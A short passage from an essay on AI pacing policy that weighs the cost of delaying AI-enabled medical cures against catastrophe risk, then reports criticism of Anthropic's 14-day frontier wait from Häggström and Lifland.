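Delay can also harm people. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to help cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, slowing AI by a year could delay some of those cures by a year. Someone who thinks the risk of catastrophe is very small could reasonably decide that the delay isn't worth it. That argument is much harder to make if the risk is anywhere near 25%, because a catastrophe would kill more people than the delay would and end the hope of later cures.

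Some critics reject the current proposals as too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Anthropic's 14-day wait amounts to slowing to 85 km/h when the driver needs to stop. Lifland also wants much longer delays but is more positive about the 14 days, partly because they give a company practice at restraint it may later have to keep up for months.
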